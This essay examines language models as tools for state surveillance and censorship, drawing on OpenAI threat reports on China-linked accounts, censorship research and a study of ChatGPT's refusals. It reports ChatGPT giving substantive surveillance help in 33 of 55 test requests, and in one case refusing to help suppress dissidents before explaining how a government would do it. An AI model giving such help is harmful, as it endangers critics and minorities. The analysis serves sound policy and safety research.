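A later case shows how far the first two tests can diverge. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, then identified and arrested him, and a Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. The domestic courts saw nothing wrong with this. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, in particular by using facial recognition against a peaceful protester.

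Error rates matter under this test in a way they don't under domestic law. Bomb threats are much rarer than criticism, so false flags in a search for them would outnumber real finds by even more than in the earlier worked example, and that would be a reason to find the programme disproportionate. A more accurate model could make the search for threats easier to justify, but not a search for peaceful critics, because silencing them isn't a legitimate aim.

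The third test is based on the harm done. A lawful programme that ruins innocent people's lives can fail it, and applying it doesn't require interpreting a treaty. But the harm is often hard to see. Nobody keeps a record of the posts people decided not to write, and a person who loses a job because of a secret list may never learn why. A huge illegal database also tends to pass the test as long as nobody has yet used it against anyone.

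| Case | Domestic law | Human rights law | Harm done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police search public posts for threats of violence | Legitimate if police powers cover it | Legitimate if the law is clear and the search is narrow | Depends on attacks prevented and people wrongly accused |
| Police list peaceful critics from public posts | Legitimate if the state has authorised it | Illegitimate | Illegitimate once critics suffer or fall silent |
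| A platform removes hate speech under its own rules | Usually legitimate | Usually legitimate, if the rules are clear and users can appeal | Depends on abuse prevented and harmless posts lost |
| A platform removes criticism on a government's orders | Legitimate if the order is lawful | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |

Human rights law is harder to apply to platform moderation because the treaties bind states, not companies. The US constitutional protection of free speech also restrains only the government, so platforms may generally remove lawful posts they dislike. Under the UN's guiding principles on business, companies should respect human rights, but nobody can sue a company for breaching the principles. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to give users reasons for removals and a way to complain. Human rights law is easier to apply when a government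 orders the removal, because the restriction is then the state's own.

Human rights law seems the best of the three for a risk taxonomy because it is the only one that reliably distinguishes searching for threats from searching for critics before anyone has been hurt. Its weakness is enforcement. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the ruling in Glukhin's favour came almost four years after his arrest, when Russia had already left the European convention.

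## Recorded uses and the proposed safeguards

Surveillance should no longer be classed as a risk that nobody has yet seen in language models. Since February 2025 there has been public evidence of people working on tools that use a language model to read social media posts, apparently for Chinese security agencies, and weaker evidence of agencies running such tools. There is still no publicly confirmed case of a particular agency using a language model to sort people's writing and then punishing someone because of the result. But the 2022 paper classed disinformation as "observed" on the basis of a student's fake blog post, which is weaker evidence than now exists for surveillance.

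The cases range from a proposal to working code to daily use. They also differ in whether the language model read the posts or only helped with code and paperwork.

### Monitoring protests and critics

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand. They had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. The pitches described a program that collects posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looks for calls to attend human rights demonstrations about China, and passes what it finds to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence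 agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. For the analysis, the code most often specified a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and run without Meta's oversight. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, so whoever wrote the code evidently thought a small model was good enough.

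OpenAI found no sign that the tool ran on its own models and could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code. Metz (2025) went a little further in The New York Times article *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, reporting that OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese security operation had built the tool. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said it was the first tool of its kind that the company had uncovered. OpenAI's written account gives much stronger evidence that the tool was built than that it was linked to the security services. The evidence for that link is the users' own sales material.

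The same accounts also had ChatGPT read, translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. The users seemed to be monitoring this political material, but they supplied the documents by hand, so the model's role was closer to translation than to mass surveillance.

OpenAI's later reports mostly describe plans for surveillance. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs. This second system would be a form of surveillance, but it would analyse bookings rather than writing. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do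 the monitoring. Other users tried to use it to identify people, such as the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but got only public information that didn't name them.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a similar request from users whose vocabulary suggested that they worked in public security. They wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

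The best evidence that an agency is already using such tools comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the user had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad. According to the reports, one province alone had 300 operators. They also described using AI, mostly open-weight models run locally, for monitoring and profiling, and experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

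OpenAI could not confirm the claims about AI. It did find online traces of other details in the reports, including an unusual hashtag and a fake obituary for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. These matches make the user more credible in general, but they give little support to the claims about monitoring, because a classifier, unlike a fake obituary, can work without appearing in public. One report described the arrest of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a language model found the tweet.

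All these cases come from reports that OpenAI chose to publish, and all involve China. OpenAI sees what people do on its own service, so it is more likely to catch sales pitches and buggy code than a finished tool running on someone else's computer. Its reports don't show how often other governments do the same thing.

### Censorship in China

The evidence of daily use is much better for censorship, but it is harder to tell whether the systems involved are language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Systems scan huge volumes of content, flag possible violations and delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, which have to censor their own users. The researchers also reviewed more than 100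 job postings for censors and concluded that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. But their definition of AI includes older programs that only label data, so the study doesn't establish how much of the censorship is done by language models.

An anecdote in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) shows how easily AI censorship can be confused with keyword filtering. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague, and the same thing happened to a second user who tried the same phrase. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, uses this to illustrate censorship that powerful AI now makes possible, but a keyword filter could also have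 blocked the messages.

A leaked dataset comes closest to the invented exchange in the 2021 entry. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes 300 gigabytes of data containing 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that instruct a language model to classify and rank sensitive material. The dataset has 38 categories, from sports and culture to politically controversial subjects. Nobody has established who wrote the prompts or whether the system was ever used. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, was describing a potential effect when he said that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information more efficient.

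Ryan and colleagues also report that the Chinese government is developing language models to monitor text, video and audio in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing in some cases. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this purpose, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers, so the state is paying for the work itself. This is an exception to the argument that a general model makes a cheap classifier for whatever a censor wants to find.

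The forecast of lower costs remains unproven. Law considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on "stability maintenance", its term for public security. A Taiwanese institute put that spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget. The total is so large and covers so much besides reading posts that even a big saving on censors might not show up in it.

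Law also describes what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. Repression makes people censor themselves or write in code, which leaves the censor's software with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Posts from abroad are only a partial substitute, because people on Weibo use different slang and allusions from people on X. This shortage of examples is consistent with the gaps that Yang and Roberts found in Baidu's encyclopedia, and it makes human censors harder to replace with software.

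The concern in the 2021 entry about how censored text would affect later models proved too mild. A 2025 Chinese national standard, which Ryan and colleagues describe, requires providers to censor the training text directly. They must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, of which 96% must pass.

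| Case | How far the evidence goes | What the language model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protest-monitoring tool, February 2025 | Building; use claimed | ChatGPT debugged code; the code assigned the analysis to Llama |
| Social media "probe", October 2025 | Planning | ChatGPT helped with plans and promotion |
| Uyghur travel warnings, October 2025 | Planning | ChatGPT helped with a proposal |
| Leaked dataset, 2025 | Building | Prompts told a model to sort text; use unknown |
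| Censorship on Chinese platforms | Daily use | Unclear, since "AI" includes older software |
| Minority-language monitoring | Building, some testing | A model would analyse text, video and audio |
| "Cyber special operations", February 2026 | Use claimed, unconfirmed | Local models reportedly monitored and profiled people |
| "Key persons" system, June 2026 | Planning | ChatGPT gave general advice on data storage |

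### When accuracy is the problem

The 2021 entry on surveillance proposes no safeguards, but the report's general discussion has some. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some applications, such as "certain kinds of surveillance tools", may cause harm even when they work with high accuracy. Their most useful suggestion is that developers question such an application as a whole before they build it.

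Developers can often make a biased chatbot less harmful by improving it, but this remedy doesn't work for a detector of dissent, which does more damage as it gets better. The report's general mitigations include better datasets, more robust models and better benchmarks, all of which would also help a censor.

The conflict is clearest for minority languages. The 2021 report treats poor performance in some languages as a harm to the people who speak them. It does harm a Uyghur speaker with a medical question, but a model that can't read Uyghur also gives that person some protection from the police. Weidinger and colleagues warn that fixing one risk can make another worse. Their example is toxic-language filters that end up working against marginalised groups, and the conflict over minority languages is at least as serious.

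Questioning an application also requires someone who is willing to abandon it. A university lab might be willing, but Tencent has a commercial reason to continue because its customers need a censorship tool to comply with the law. The maker of a general-purpose model has no single application to question.

### Refusals

The remaining proposals are mainly about access. The 2021 report mentions publication norms, regulation and "obstructing access" for people who want to cause harm. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues called responsible release and monitoring of use a key mitigation for malicious uses in general. A provider that controls access can train its model to refuse harmful requests, so how often models refuse is also relevant.

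For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent 55 plain requests for help with surveillance to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. They stayed logged out, started a new session for each request, and asked for one paragraph or for code. A researcher read every reply. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests (60%).

| Type of request | Requests | Share with substantive help |
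| --- | --- | --- |
| Several kinds of surveillance combined | 4 | 100% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 7 | 85.7% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 11 | 36.4% |
| Automated multi-step surveillance | 7 | 28.6% |
| All 55, including three types not shown | 55 | 60.0% |

The 60% describes only the requests Hussain and Vincent tested and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps people who ask about surveillance. They chose the requests by hand, adjusted them after pilot tests and say the set isn't representative. They ran each request once, one person did the coding, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version answered. Many requests concerned cameras or face recognition, which the 2021 entry doesn't cover. The figure for disinformation and censorship represents four of eleven requests, so one different reply would have changed it by nine percentage points. That group also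 combines censorship with fake news and bot networks.

The study also tested mainly whether ChatGPT would explain or design a surveillance system. Whether it would sort posts by their attitude to the government is a separate question, and probably a harder one for a provider, because a request to label 200 comments as critical or supportive sounds like market research, while a request for a covert listening network is more obviously suspicious.

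The study shows that refusals are unreliable. In one case ChatGPT declined to help suppress political dissidents and then described how a government would use AI to do it. Hussain and Vincent concede that much of the material is available elsewhere and that a skilled engineer would probably manage without it. They expect less skilled people and states with little technical capacity to benefit, because they no longer have to piece the information together.

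Even a firm refusal may achieve little if the user has other options. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked for help with the wording of a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### Monitoring the users

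Monitoring has a better record than refusals, since OpenAI used it to find the accounts it banned. But in a 2022 discussion of disinformation, Weidinger and colleagues warned that a provider may need to know a user's intention in order to judge whether a use is harmful, and that finding out may be impossible or may threaten the user's privacy.

Three years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described much the same problem. It places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour over time instead of single exchanges. Between February 2024 and the report's publication, it disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds.

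A provider can sometimes learn what a user intends, but the surveillance cases suggest that OpenAI did so largely because the users revealed their purpose. They pasted in sales pitches that named the security services as customers, and one had ChatGPT write what looked like an annual performance review. A more careful operator would have asked only for help with a program that downloads posts and sends them to a model, which thousands of honest programmers also ask for.

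The privacy concern is also valid. To learn why someone is sorting posts, a provider has to look at what else that person has typed. Even then, a scholar of Chinese censorship could easily resemble a censor. People who know that a provider reads their conversations for signs of bad intent may also become more guarded in them, which is the kind of chilling effect the safeguard is meant to prevent. Looking for patterns across an account flags fewer innocent people, but it requires the provider to examine more of each person's activity.

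Monitoring has probably been most valuable so far for the evidence it produced. Without OpenAI's reports, outsiders would know very little about these tools. Monitoring is much less effective at preventing their use, because a banned programmer loses the model's help but can keep running the program.

### Models without a provider

Both DeepMind texts put much of the responsibility on developers, partly because only "a few research groups and application developers" had access to raw models. That was a fair description in 2021 but no longer is, because a protest-monitoring tool can now use a model downloaded free from Meta, and a provincial police force can experiment with DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

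Meta can't see what text a downloaded copy of Llama processes, has no user account to suspend, and can't recall the copy. Publication norms could affect which models companies release in future, but they don't affect models already released, and text classification doesn't require the newest model. A norm among American companies would also leave Chinese models available.

Safeguards applied by the provider fail for state-run models. Ryan and colleagues describe Chinese rules that compel AI providers to detect, restrict or remove content that "subverts state power". A provider that monitors its users under these rules is helping the state censor them.

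That leaves the people under surveillance to protect themselves. Law advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly and avoid the puns and homophones common in China, so that censors can't collect coded language as training data. The advice is clever, but following it means taking a risk for the benefit of others. Plain criticism is the easiest for any classifier to find, so the advice suits someone writing from London much better than someone with family in Shanghai.

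### Law and contracts

Regulation can reach users whom no provider monitors, if the government wants to restrain them. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of the model, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, systems that infer political opinions from biometric data such as faces, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

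None of these bans is aimed at software that analyzes what people write. The ban on inferring someone's politics from biometric data generally doesn't cover a program that infers them from posts, because posts aren't biometric data. The social scoring ban might apply if an authority used the posts to rate people and then denied them housing or a job. Police software that profiles suspects can count as "high-risk", but the Act permits high-risk systems under conditions. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, the reason a government would be most likely to give. Russian police used both facial recognition and Telegram monitoring against Nikolay Glukhin, and only the facial recognition resembles something on the EU's list.

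Hussain and Vincent identify another gap: the bans apply to deployed systems and may not cover a chatbot that explains how to build one. They propose that regulators require providers to test whether their chatbots give such explanations and publish the results. That seems sensible for public chatbots, though it would not affect a model that a ministry runs on its own server.

Providers' own rules have a different weakness because they have to define whose surveillance is unacceptable. OpenAI said the Chinese accounts it reported in October 2025 broke its policies on national security uses. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to "surveil communities" as part of the company's mission. This covers the Chinese cases well but does not specify what the company would do if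 an elected government wanted the same tool.

OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to allow use of its models in classified settings is a partial answer. According to Hussain and Vincent, the agreement relies on contractual red lines against uses such as mass domestic surveillance, and on keeping the models in the cloud. Keeping them there means OpenAI can cut off the department's access, which Meta can't do with Llama because users can hold their own copies. But how much the red lines prohibit depends on what counts as "mass" and "domestic". An agency could argue that sorting public posts about one protest isn't mass surveillance, or isn't surveillance at all. OpenAI would also have to learn of a breach before it could act, and very few people outside the government could notice one in a classified system.
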